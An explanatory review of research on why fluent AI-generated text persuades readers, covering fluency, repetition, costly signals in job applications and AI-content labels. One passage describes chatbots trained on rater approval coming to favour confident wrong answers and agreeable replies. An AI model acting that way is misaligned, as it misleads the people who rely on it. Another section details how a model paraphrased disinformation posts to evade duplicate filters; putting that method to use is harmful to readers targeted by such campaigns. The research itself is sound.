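# How fluent AI text persuades, and what heavy exposure to it does to people

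## How readers judge text and how chatbots produce it

A language model is an AI system that generates text by predicting the next piece of text. A chatbot is a language model trained to converse. Chatbots' answers are usually grammatical, well organised, detailed and confident, even when they are wrong. This matters because readers seldom check what they read and instead judge it by easily noticed signs, such as how smoothly it reads or how sure its author sounds. Research on how AI text persuades, and on what heavy exposure to it does to people, therefore combines older research on the psychology of persuasion with much newer studies of chatbots and their users.

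OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, but the number of separate people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in an earlier OpenAI study, which says the company counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie. One person with two accounts or two devices could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

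That earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), used automated classifiers to sort about a million messages from adult users. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. In about half of all messages, users sought information or advice, where it matters most whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, though at this scale that is still a great many messages.

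### Why readers use shortcuts

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easy one. Readers often replace "is this true?" with "does it read well?" or "does the author sound qualified?" because checking takes a lot of work. A paragraph on the side effects of a drug may contain half a dozen claims, and checking them would mean finding the trials, understanding the statistics and working out which trials the paragraph left out. Nobody does this for more than a small fraction of what they read in a day.

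Judging a text by signs such as credentials and careful editing is usually sensible. Before software could write, someone who wrote clearly about kidney disease had generally spent years around the subject, and a publisher who paid for an editor had often paid for some fact-checking as well. Credentials are also informative, since doctors know more about medicine than strangers do. A reader who relies on these signs will be right more often than one who trusts at random, and won't have to spend hours checking. Even processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to take in, may carry some information about the text. These shortcuts fail when the sign is present without the quality, as when a firm hires a good copywriter for a bad product.

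### Two models of persuasion

Psychologists mostly describe this behaviour with one of two models. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a message can change an attitude by two routes. On the central route, the reader thinks through the arguments and draws on other things they know. On the peripheral route, the reader relies on a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert source. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments, and its likelihood depends on the person's motivation and ability (Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook account).

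Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes nearly the same distinction under other names. Systematic processing takes effort, so a person must be both able and motivated to pay attention to an issue (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015). Heuristic processing needs much less time and knowledge, and can happen almost automatically. In an earlier chapter on the heuristic side of the model, Chaiken argued that people often change their opinions after very little processing, relying on surface features of a message. *Central and Peripheral Routes*, an early paper on the Petty and Cacioppo model, likens that model's distinction to Chaiken's and traces the general idea back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*.

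Suppose a chatbot advises two homeowners to refinance their mortgages, which would cost each of them a $3,000 fee and save $60 a month. One plans to move in two years. She takes the central route, dividing the fee by the monthly saving, and rejects the advice because she would need 50 months to break even. The other is tired and has no plans either way. He takes the peripheral route and decides the advice is sound because it has tidy headings, exact figures and a calm tone. Either of them might take the other route on another day, since the models describe how people process a particular message, not types of people.

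Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the idea by having participants read a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Some participants expected to discuss the message's topic at a later session, and the rest expected to discuss a different topic. Among those who expected to discuss the message's topic, six arguments changed opinions significantly more than two, and the communicator's likability had no significant effect. Among the rest, likability changed opinions but the number of arguments did not. The number of arguments is a slightly awkward measure of careful reading, because a reader can count arguments without weighing them.

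A cue about who wrote a text can affect how logical readers find it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, asked 505 people in the United States to rate how logical news comments were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Some participants saw a label crediting a human, some saw one crediting an AI, and some saw no label, but the comments all came from the same pool. Fallacious comments scored 2.40 on average with no label, 2.53 with the AI label and 3.35 with the human label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. The human label seems to have made people less critical of fallacies, while the AI label did little to make them more critical. This happened even though participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and knew they had to judge logic. Those who saw a label crediting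 a human, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits with their having thought less carefully about the comments but does not prove it.

Both models assume two qualitatively different routes to a judgment, but Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) propose a single one. On their view, "an expert wrote this" and "the trial halved the death rate" are both pieces of evidence, and a reader reasons from either in the same way, though some evidence is harder to use. In many of the classic experiments the cues were short and the arguments long, so the cues may have influenced inattentive readers more because they were easier to use. The dispute matters less for AI text than one might expect, because on either account a reader with little time or knowledge will use whatever is easiest, and the surface of a text is nearly always easier to use than its substance.

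Careful reading offers only partial protection. When a text's arguments are ambiguous, a cue such as polish can bias how even a careful reader interprets them. The heuristic-systematic model also holds that people stop thinking once they feel confident enough for the purpose at hand, so a text that inspires confidence early can cut their thinking short.

### Language models and recommender systems

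A language model is a mathematical function that takes a string of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. After "The capital of Australia is", a decent model will give "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a lower one. Software picks a token, adds it to the string and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers so that it predicts the next word across an enormous body of text. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but it learns to produce likely text, and a popular mistake can be more likely than the truth. In post-training, developers push the model towards good responses by showing it ideal answers, having it practise on questions with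 known solutions, or training it on human feedback. Training on human feedback means adjusting the model towards answers that people rate highly, often using a second model that has learned to predict the ratings.

The outcome then depends on what counts as a good response. A computer can check the answer to an arithmetic question, but advice about a difficult colleague has no right answer to check against, so its quality is judged largely by whether people like it. Chatbots can also search the web before they answer, which gives them better material, but the reader still receives the result as finished prose.

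Unlike a chatbot, a recommender system chooses and orders existing items for each user, as in a social media feed. When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts or videos, predicts how likely the person is to click, watch, comment on or share each one, combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. It then records what the person does and uses that data to improve later predictions. Developers call this activity engagement, a term that covers clicks, reactions, messages, time spent and return visits. When a misleading post reaches the top of a feed, the recommender has promoted something that someone else wrote, whereas a chatbot composes its own answer for the person who asked.

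### How text comes to exploit a shortcut

Any cue occasionally misleads readers by chance. It misleads them regularly when some process favours text that has the cue, whether or not the text also has the quality readers infer from it. With chatbots, this can happen in three ways, which differ in who intends what.

The plainest case is deliberate persuasion. A political campaign, an advertiser or a fraudster asks a model for text that will change minds. The intent comes from the person who wrote the request, and the model makes an old practice faster and cheaper.

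A company may also optimise its chatbot for approval or use. For example, it might test two versions and keep the one that users rate higher or return to more often. If users enjoy agreement, the company will tend to keep the more agreeable version. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting to change anyone's beliefs, although the company chose the measure and stands to gain from it.

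Sometimes chatbots learn to sound convincing without anyone intending it. The people who rate answers during training are often short of time and unfamiliar with the subject, so they occasionally prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Training then makes the confident manner more common, because it partly rewards whatever looks accurate to raters, even when developers asked for accuracy.

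In practice, the line between optimising for use and rewarding something by accident can blur. A company that discovers an accidental effect, sees that usage has gone up and leaves the effect in place has made a choice. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A law against fraud can be used against a fraudster, but it does nothing about a rating process that rewards bluster. The evidence differs too. When researchers instruct a model to persuade, they learn what it can do on request, but little about how often it shifts opinions when someone only wanted help with a letter.

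### How to read the evidence

Studies that assign people to conditions at random give much stronger evidence of cause than studies that only find a correlation. Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned who saw which label, so the groups should have been alike in everything else, and the difference in ratings can be attributed to the labels. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users, however, chatbots may cause loneliness, lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else, such as unemployment, may cause both. Following the same people over months helps to establish which came first, but it does not rule out a hidden common cause. Even in a randomised trial, a comparison between people who used their assigned chatbot a lot and those who used it a little is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it.

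Studies without any comparison group are weaker still. *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model* (Hou, 2025) collected 11,942 comments about AI-generated rumours from Chinese platforms and classed 90.5% of them as showing peripheral processing. Hou attributes this to the realism of AI content, but comments on rumours made without AI might look the same. Three-quarters of the peripheral comments were also classed as "emotional expression", and many of these demanded punishment for the rumour-mongers, which suggests that their writers had not been persuaded.

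Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If agreement with a claim rises from 40% to 50%, it has risen by 10 percentage points, or 25% of its starting level. Persuasion studies often have people rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the average shift in points on that scale. An average shift of 10 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

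When studies use different scales, researchers compare them with a standardised effect size, most often Cohen's d. It divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals within the groups vary:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a d of 0.2 puts the average person in the higher group above 58% of the lower group, and a d of 0.8 puts them above 79%. The labels are only rough guides. A small effect on a billion people may matter more than a large one on a few hundred, if the small effect lasts and holds outside the laboratory.

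A result is usually called "statistically significant" if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A significant effect can still be small. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at that threshold has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if there are no real effects. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a study by filing a dated public plan with their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before they collect or analyse the data. Readers can then tell a prediction that came true from a pattern someone noticed afterwards. Preregistration cannot fix a badly designed study. An unplanned result may still be correct, but it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

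## Why text that is easy to read seems true

Processing fluency differs from cues such as a doctor's title because readers seldom realise they are using it. Psychologists usually explain its effect on belief in four steps. Something makes a statement easy to take in, such as clear print, plain wording or an earlier encounter with the same claim. The reader notices the ease, though often only vaguely. They then attribute it to the statement being true, when it may have come from the print or the wording. Finally, they believe the statement a little more than they would a harder version.

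Readers can mistake why a sentence felt easy to read, because noticing the feeling is easier than working out its cause. A reader who knew that the typeface was responsible would have good reason to ignore the feeling.

### Evidence from print and repetition

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) used coloured text to test whether statements that are easier to read seem more true. They had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements about where cities are, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and the rest in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly more often. Because colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, the experiment isolates ease of reading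 unusually well. But the effect was tiny (d of about 0.13).

The effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may not be reliable either. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. After combining these results with those of published experiments, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

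Repetition works much more dependably, according to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, which compares the two methods. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. Lynn Hasher and two colleagues first reported it in 1977. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes their experiment. Participants rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In the later sessions, half of the statements were repeats. Ratings of the repeats rose from one session to the next, as much for false statements as for true ones.

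Hassan and Barber wanted to know what happens after many repetitions. In their first experiment, 51 people saw 50 trivia statements between one and nine times each while rating how interesting they were. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The repeated statements averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76, a large difference (d = 1.00). A second experiment went up to 27 repetitions. In both, belief kept rising but by less each time, roughly following a logarithmic curve:

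$$\text{truth rating} \approx a + b\,\log(n + 1)$$

n is the number of earlier exposures, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, the first exposure raises belief as much as the next two combined, or the four after those. Someone spreading a false claim therefore gains more by showing it to new people twice than by showing it to the same people a twentieth time.

Most estimates are smaller than Hassan and Barber's. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. For news headlines it was only 0.17, perhaps because people are warier of social media posts than of trivia.

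Repetition may also raise belief by means other than making a statement easier to process. According to the referential theory, which Ye and colleagues discuss, a statement seems true when its ideas fit together in the reader's memory, and repetition strengthens the links between them. The two accounts are compatible, since a well-connected idea should also be easier to process. Still, the evidence for fluency is somewhat hard to interpret, because repetition has a solid effect on belief but changes more than ease, while changing the colour of the text, which alters only ease, has a weak and disputed effect.

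### Why people take ease as a sign of truth

The most common explanation is that people have learned from experience to associate ease of reading with truth. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the right answer tends to come up more often than any single wrong one. Most people have read that Canberra is the capital of Australia far more often than that Perth is. If familiar, easily processed statements have mostly turned out to be true, it is sensible to treat ease as a sign of truth.

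If this account is right, the habit should change when ease no longer goes with truth. Ye and colleagues note that in some experiments, participants learn to associate ease with falsehood, and the illusory truth effect reverses. People may not learn this so clearly from ordinary experience. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed 60 statements about invented products to 527 people. For some participants, 20% of the statements carried an "Advertising" label, and for others 60% did. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones in both groups, and the share of advertising made no difference. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, people who saw more advertising were more likely to guess that a statement had come from an advertisement. This suggests that people do notice such proportions,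 but they apparently didn't use that knowledge when judging truth.

Whether the habit serves readers well depends on cue validity, which is how well a cue separates true or competent text from false or incompetent text. Bayes' rule shows how much a cue should change someone's mind. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that half of all texts on some subject are accurate, and that 80% of the accurate ones are polished but only 30% of the inaccurate ones are. The probability that a polished text is accurate is then:

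$$P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{polished}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.50}{0.80 \times 0.50 + 0.30 \times 0.50} \approx 0.727$$

Polish raises the probability from 50% to about 73%. Now suppose that writers start using language models, so that 95% of accurate texts and 90% of inaccurate ones are polished:

$$P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{polished}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.50}{0.95 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.50} \approx 0.514$$

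A polished text now has only a 51% chance of being true, but a reader with the old habit still puts it at 73%, a little over 21 percentage points too high. Someone who accepts every polished text and rejects every rough one used to be right 75% of the time and is now right only 52.5% of the time.

In the example, half of the texts are accurate both before and after, and the reader does worse only because inaccurate texts have come to look like accurate ones. Polish used to indicate quality because unqualified writers found it harder to produce, but it no longer does. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 participants could not tell fluent fabrications from true text.

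### Messages from GPT-4o and from people

Whether readers actually find AI text easier to read is a separate question, which *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better* tests in four experiments. They compared persuasive messages from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with messages from lay writers.

In the first two experiments, the human messages were easier to read by an objective measure, but readers found GPT-4o's messages easier, judged them more truthful and liked them more. For the third experiment, the researchers matched the two sets of messages on objective reading ease and saw the same pattern. GPT-4o might still have had an advantage if it chose more typical arguments, which readers would have met before, so the researchers also matched the arguments in the fourth experiment. Readers again rated GPT-4o's messages higher in all three respects.

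The gap between measured and felt ease is less strange than it sounds, because the usual formulas measure very little. The Flesch Reading Ease score, for example, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A higher score means easier text. Shuffling the sentences of a clear explanation could turn it into nonsense without changing its score. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and the human debaters' text also scored as easier than GPT-4's by this formula. Readers may respond to things the formula leaves out, such as a sensible order of ideas.

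Readers may also respond to predictability. On one account of reading, people constantly guess what comes next, so the likely continuations a language model produces should seldom surprise them. The GPT-4o researchers discuss this explanation, but it is somewhat too simple. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human articles with AI rewrites. The rewrites were more predictable but took more time to read per word. Their total reading time was slightly lower, but they also contained fewer words. A model trained on human eye movements predicted these reading times, so the result needs checking with real readers.

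*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* also supports the basic finding about felt ease. In its experiment, participants compared pairs of texts, one by a human and one by an AI, and found the AI text more readable in about 70% of pairs. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, which was usually wrong. Those who received feedback on their answers partly unlearned this assumption, while the others held on to it much more strongly. This fits the learning account, though participants were judging who wrote the text, not whether it was true. A person who reads a chatbot's answer about tax law rarely gets such prompt feedback, and may never find out that the answer was wrong.

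The GPT-4o experiments do not show that ease made the messages persuasive. Readers rated the same messages for ease, truth and likeability. Liking a message's tone might have led someone to rate it easier and truer, and someone who already agreed with it might have found it easier to read. Even messages with matching arguments can differ in how many checkable factual claims they make. A better test would vary how easy GPT-4o's text feels while keeping its claims the same, and measure people's opinions before and after reading. It would also help to include professional writers, who might do better than lay writers against GPT-4o.

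*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) comes somewhat closer to linking ease with confidence. Authors were more confident in their edits when the abstract they edited was written by AI rather than by a person. Confidence was moderately correlated with how readable they found the abstract (r = 0.48), and the difference in confidence largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for readability. This is consistent with ease producing the confidence, but the researchers did not manipulate readability, so something else could explain both. The extra confidence did not come with better results, since reviewers were about equally likely to accept both kinds of abstract when authors did not know who had written the original.

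Sounding credible may not be enough to change what people do. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed scientific texts repeatedly from one AI to another and asked people to compare the results with the originals. People found a cautious text about artificial sweeteners more credible, and trusted it more, after it had gone through about a hundred rounds. They also rated its level of confidence as more appropriate (4.74 on average, up from 3.72). Their intentions to act on the text did not rise to match. The AIs had made cautious wording more assertive, so readers were responding to a change in meaning as well as style.

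### One claim in many wordings

Language models also make it easy to repeat a claim in different words. Propagandists have long posted identical messages from many accounts, a tactic researchers call CopyPasta, but platforms and readers can spot the duplicates. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, studied a variant they call AIPasta, in which a model rewords the message many times so that the posts seem to come from separate people who happen to agree. Rewording probably does little to weaken the effect of repetition. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, reworded repetitions raised belief about as much as exact ones, though only 16 of the 366 estimates came from reworded statements.

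Dash and colleagues took real posts from two American campaigns, #StopTheSteal, about the 2020 presidential election, and #Plandemic, about COVID-19. They told GPT-3.5 to reorder each post and replace as many words as possible while keeping its length and meaning. One original post warned that the vaccine was more dangerous than the virus and could cause "Thrombosis, Embolism, Stroke". GPT-3.5 changed these to blood clots and strokes, and opened the warning with phrases such as "Just a heads up". Vocabulary became 44% more varied on average, while similarity of meaning fell by only about 7%.

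The researchers then assigned 1,200 American adults to see AIPasta, CopyPasta or control posts. Each person saw two feeds, one per campaign. In the AIPasta and CopyPasta feeds, seven of the ten posts repeated the campaign's message. People who saw AIPasta thought that more people agreed with the campaign's broad false claim than the control group did. The estimated rise was 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2), so the real effect could be close to zero. The estimated rise for CopyPasta was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

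The difference between 1.7 and 1.2 was far from significant (p = 0.49), so it does not show that AIPasta works better than CopyPasta. Neither tactic significantly raised belief in the false claims across the whole sample. Belief in the exact claim increased more among Republicans who saw AIPasta than among Democrats who did, but that comparison was unplanned and only just reached significance (p = 0.046). AIPasta also did not hide the campaign's intent to persuade, which people rated at 5.20 out of 6, compared with 5.14 for CopyPasta.

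The clearest difference from the control group was that people who saw CopyPasta were less willing to share one of the posts, whereas AIPasta caused no significant drop. The difficulty of detecting AIPasta may matter more in practice. It could get past filters that look for near-identical posts, and five AI-text detectors did little better than guessing, with average success rates between 51% and 64%.

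The experiment may have understated the effect on belief. Participants saw each campaign's posts only once, and many probably already had firm views on a stolen election. Dash and colleagues also point out that fluency affects judgments most when some items feel easier to process than others, as when people rate old and new statements together. Their participants rated only the repeated message for each campaign, so they had little to compare it with. By the same reasoning, though this is a guess, polished writing may persuade people less once nearly everything they read is polished.

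### When ease matters less

The illusory truth effect almost vanishes when people judge the truth of statements as they first read them. Ye and colleagues put it at 0.10 in such studies, compared with 0.47 when people simply read. In a second experiment, Bell and colleagues had participants rate the truth of each product statement at first reading, and the participants later judged new and repeated statements equally true. The products were invented, so the participants can't have been relying on facts they already knew. However, *"Questioning" the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) describes earlier work in which checking for accuracy helped only when people had relevant knowledge. Some studies also suggest that the protection fades after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference in the meta-analysis.

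Distrust can help too, if it is specific enough. When researchers gave participants signs that particular statements were false, such as corrections or an unreliable speaker, repeated statements seemed slightly less true than new ones, with an average effect of −0.18. An "Advertising" label did not have this effect in Bell and colleagues' first experiment, perhaps because an advertisement can be self-serving and still be true. Sometimes people judge a statement by its source and entirely disregard how easy it is to process. In one experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants relied on whether a statement came from an expert or a layperson. Adding a picture, which should have made the statement easier to process without providing evidence for it, had no effect.

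Phrasing claims as questions also partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Mattavelli and colleagues showed 100 people obscure claims, either as statements ("The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia") or as questions. Repetition had a large effect on belief in the statements (d = 0.87) and a small, non-significant one on belief in the claims phrased as questions (d = 0.24). In a second experiment with 325 people, repeating questions did increase belief, but much less than repeating statements did, even when participants first saw the claims as questions and later judged them as statements. Chatbots usually answer users' questions with a series of statements.

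Making a judgment feel harder does not always lower belief. In two preregistered experiments with 128 and 135 participants, reported in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), people thought of either two or six reasons why a news headline might be true or false. Thinking of six reasons felt harder, but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on how credible people found the headlines. Whether the reasons were for or against the headline mattered far more. In the first experiment, people who argued for a headline rated its credibility at 4.92 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.65 for people who argued against it.

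These experiments varied how easy it was to think of reasons, not how easy the text was to read. Even the easier task was hard, with a median difficulty of 6.83 out of 9 in the first experiment, compared with 8.00 for the harder one, which means few participants can have experienced much ease. Headlines that felt more familiar seemed more credible (r = 0.40), as research on repetition would predict, but a headline may also feel familiar because it fits what people already believe.

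## What polished writing signals once it is cheap, and what labels add

A costly signal is a sign of quality that people can trust because the unqualified find it harder to produce. The best evidence on whether writing is still such a signal comes from job applications, where researchers can see what employers read, whom they hired and often how the work turned out.

### Spence's model of costly signals

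The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973 to explain how employers could learn something about an applicant from a degree even if studying did not make anyone better at the job.

The same reasoning applies to a cover letter. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a good letter improves an applicant's chances by enough to be worth three hours of effort. A skilled writer can produce one in an hour, while an unskilled writer needs four. The skilled writer comes out two hours ahead by writing it, and the unskilled writer would end up an hour behind. Only the skilled therefore write good letters, and an employer who receives one can infer that the applicant is skilled. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. It requires the value of the letter, v, to fall between the two costs:

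$$c_{\text{skilled}} < v < c_{\text{unskilled}}$$

The letter can take little effort to write, as long as the effort required differs in this way. If it took everyone six hours, nobody would write it.

Now suppose that a language model lets skilled and unskilled applicants alike write a good letter in five minutes. Everyone sends one, which economists call a pooling equilibrium. If a quarter of the applicants are skilled, someone who sends a good letter has a one-in-four chance of being skilled, the same as before the employer read it. Applicants may still feel obliged to send good letters, because a bad one would stand out.

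### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for a signal of this kind on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief proposal. They collected data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five were about how well the proposal was tailored to the job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the post and understood its goal. The other four were relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone.

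Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. Employers seem to have valued tailoring rather than polish, since the four general criteria made no significant difference to hiring when Galdin and Silbert analysed the two groups of criteria separately.

Freelancers spent about a minute and a half on average between opening a job post and applying. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could see how tailored a proposal was, but not how long the freelancer had spent.

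In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. In the 2024 data, proposals written with it averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. By then, an improvement of one standard deviation in the score was worth about $15 to a freelancer, 42% less than before language models. That is still well above zero, although Galdin and Silbert describe employers as willing to pay for tailored applications before language models but not after. A proposal's score also no longer predicted a five-star rating, while the time a freelancer spent on it still did. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer were less tailored, so employers could no longer use tailoring to guess at effort.

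To work out who gains and who loses, the researchers built a mathematical model of the market from the earlier data and then removed the proposals, so simulated employers could judge freelancers only by price and details such as reputation and country. These employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to need higher pay, and without proposals they could not show that they were worth it. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers were about as well off as before because they paid less for less able workers.

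These figures describe a market in which proposals are worthless as signals, and the real market had not reached that point by 2024. Galdin and Silbert also had to estimate each freelancer's ability from their price and the time they spent applying, so the result depends on how well those two measures reflect ability.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a cover letter shared with the job post. Only freelancers on certain paid plans had access to the tool, so the researchers could compare them with everyone else. Using the tool raised tailoring by an estimated 1.31 standard deviations, and access most helped freelancers who had previously written generic letters. This narrowed the differences between applicants,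 much as in Spence's model when both costs fall.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting an applicant for a private chat) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers gave less credit for tailoring at every level, from the least tailored letters to the most, so the drop was not just a matter of extra tailoring ceasing to help past a certain point. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and freelancers who wrote their letters without it also got less credit for tailoring them. Those letters lost about 36% of the benefit of tailoring, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool.

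### When writing help leaves the signal intact

AI help can improve a person's writing without improving their results. *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The researchers attribute this to the improvements being concentrated in the standard parts of a letter, which influence recruiters less. This fits the evidence from Freelancer.com that employers valued tailoring and gave no detectable credit for general good writing. In the cover letter experiments, the models also removed grammatical errors but made the letters less readable by using longer words.

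The applicants used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very dated. One of the researchers says more powerful tools will have a greater influence on hiring, according to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a university newsletter's repost of the announcement.

In some circumstances, AI can make a signal more informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, describe the quality of a pitch, s, with a simple equation:

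$$s = a + e_n + G\,e_g + \epsilon$$

Here a is the writer's effort, eₙ is their expertise, e_g is the boost they get from AI, and ε is chance. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it is not. An employer wants to know the writer's expertise but sees only the quality of the pitch. If AI helps novices about as much as experts, or somewhat more, the two become harder to tell apart. If it helps experts much more, perhaps because they know what to ask for, the gap between experts' and novices' pitches widens and expertise becomes easier to recognise.

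Cowgill and colleagues found both patterns in experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. When the writers had access to it, employers and investors made 4% to 9% larger errors in judging their expertise. But for writers from non-English-speaking countries, access made the judgments more accurate. ChatGPT helped the experts among them considerably more than the novices, presumably because clumsy English had hidden some of what the experts knew.

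Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, reached a similar conclusion about an older kind of software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. In an experiment with 480,948 jobseekers, employers hired more of those who received the help and, according to Cui and colleagues' account, were no less satisfied with them. If spelling mistakes had been a reliable sign of a bad worker, hiding them should have left employers less satisfied. Software that makes writing easier removes the information employers got from its difficulty, but it can also remove errors that obscured what an applicant had to say.

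### Who can adapt

Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com adapted quickly. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened within a month of the tool's launch. It fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and by 28.5% among those who had not. Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, which summarises a freelancer's past work and reviews, and the score's link with callbacks grew by 22%. The share of jobs that employers filled, the share that freelancers completed and the wages they earned stayed about the same, at least over the first few months.

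Other evaluators also turned to information that is harder to fake. When applicants could use ChatGPT, the employers and investors in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments wanted 6% to 9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background checks. In the Tilburg research, recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued high-quality letters written by people more. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job as a trial. These methods take more time than reading a letter, and relying on past work makes it harder for newcomers to get started.

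Ordinary readers may find it harder to adapt than employers did. The employers probably did not learn from bad hires, since few hired often enough. Cui and colleagues suggest that they may have heard about generative AI or noticed an unusual number of polished letters. Readers of news articles and chatbot answers could notice the same things. But an employer could typically compare around 50 applications for the same job, was about to spend money on one of them, and could see the applicants' reviews. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets one polished answer, with nothing to compare it with and no record of how often similar answers have been right. The earlier experiment with advertising labels also suggested that people may not judge what they read differently just because they notice that a cue has become less useful.

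### Labels for AI-generated text

If readers can no longer learn much from the writing, a label might give them other information. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy AI-generated or manipulated content to label it. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have created similar rules, but neither passed. Such a label is an unreliable signal unless someone enforces the rule, because a dishonest writer can easily leave it off. It also describes how a text was produced, which is only indirectly related to whether the text is true.

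*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label changes how persuasive a message is. In July 2024, the researchers asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Everyone then read a message in favour of the policy, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and corrected for factual errors. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

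On average, support rose by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of the people who saw it believed the label. It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. The interval is still consistent with the label removing up to about a sixth of the message's influence. Among older participants, the AI label may also have reduced persuasion slightly compared with the human label.

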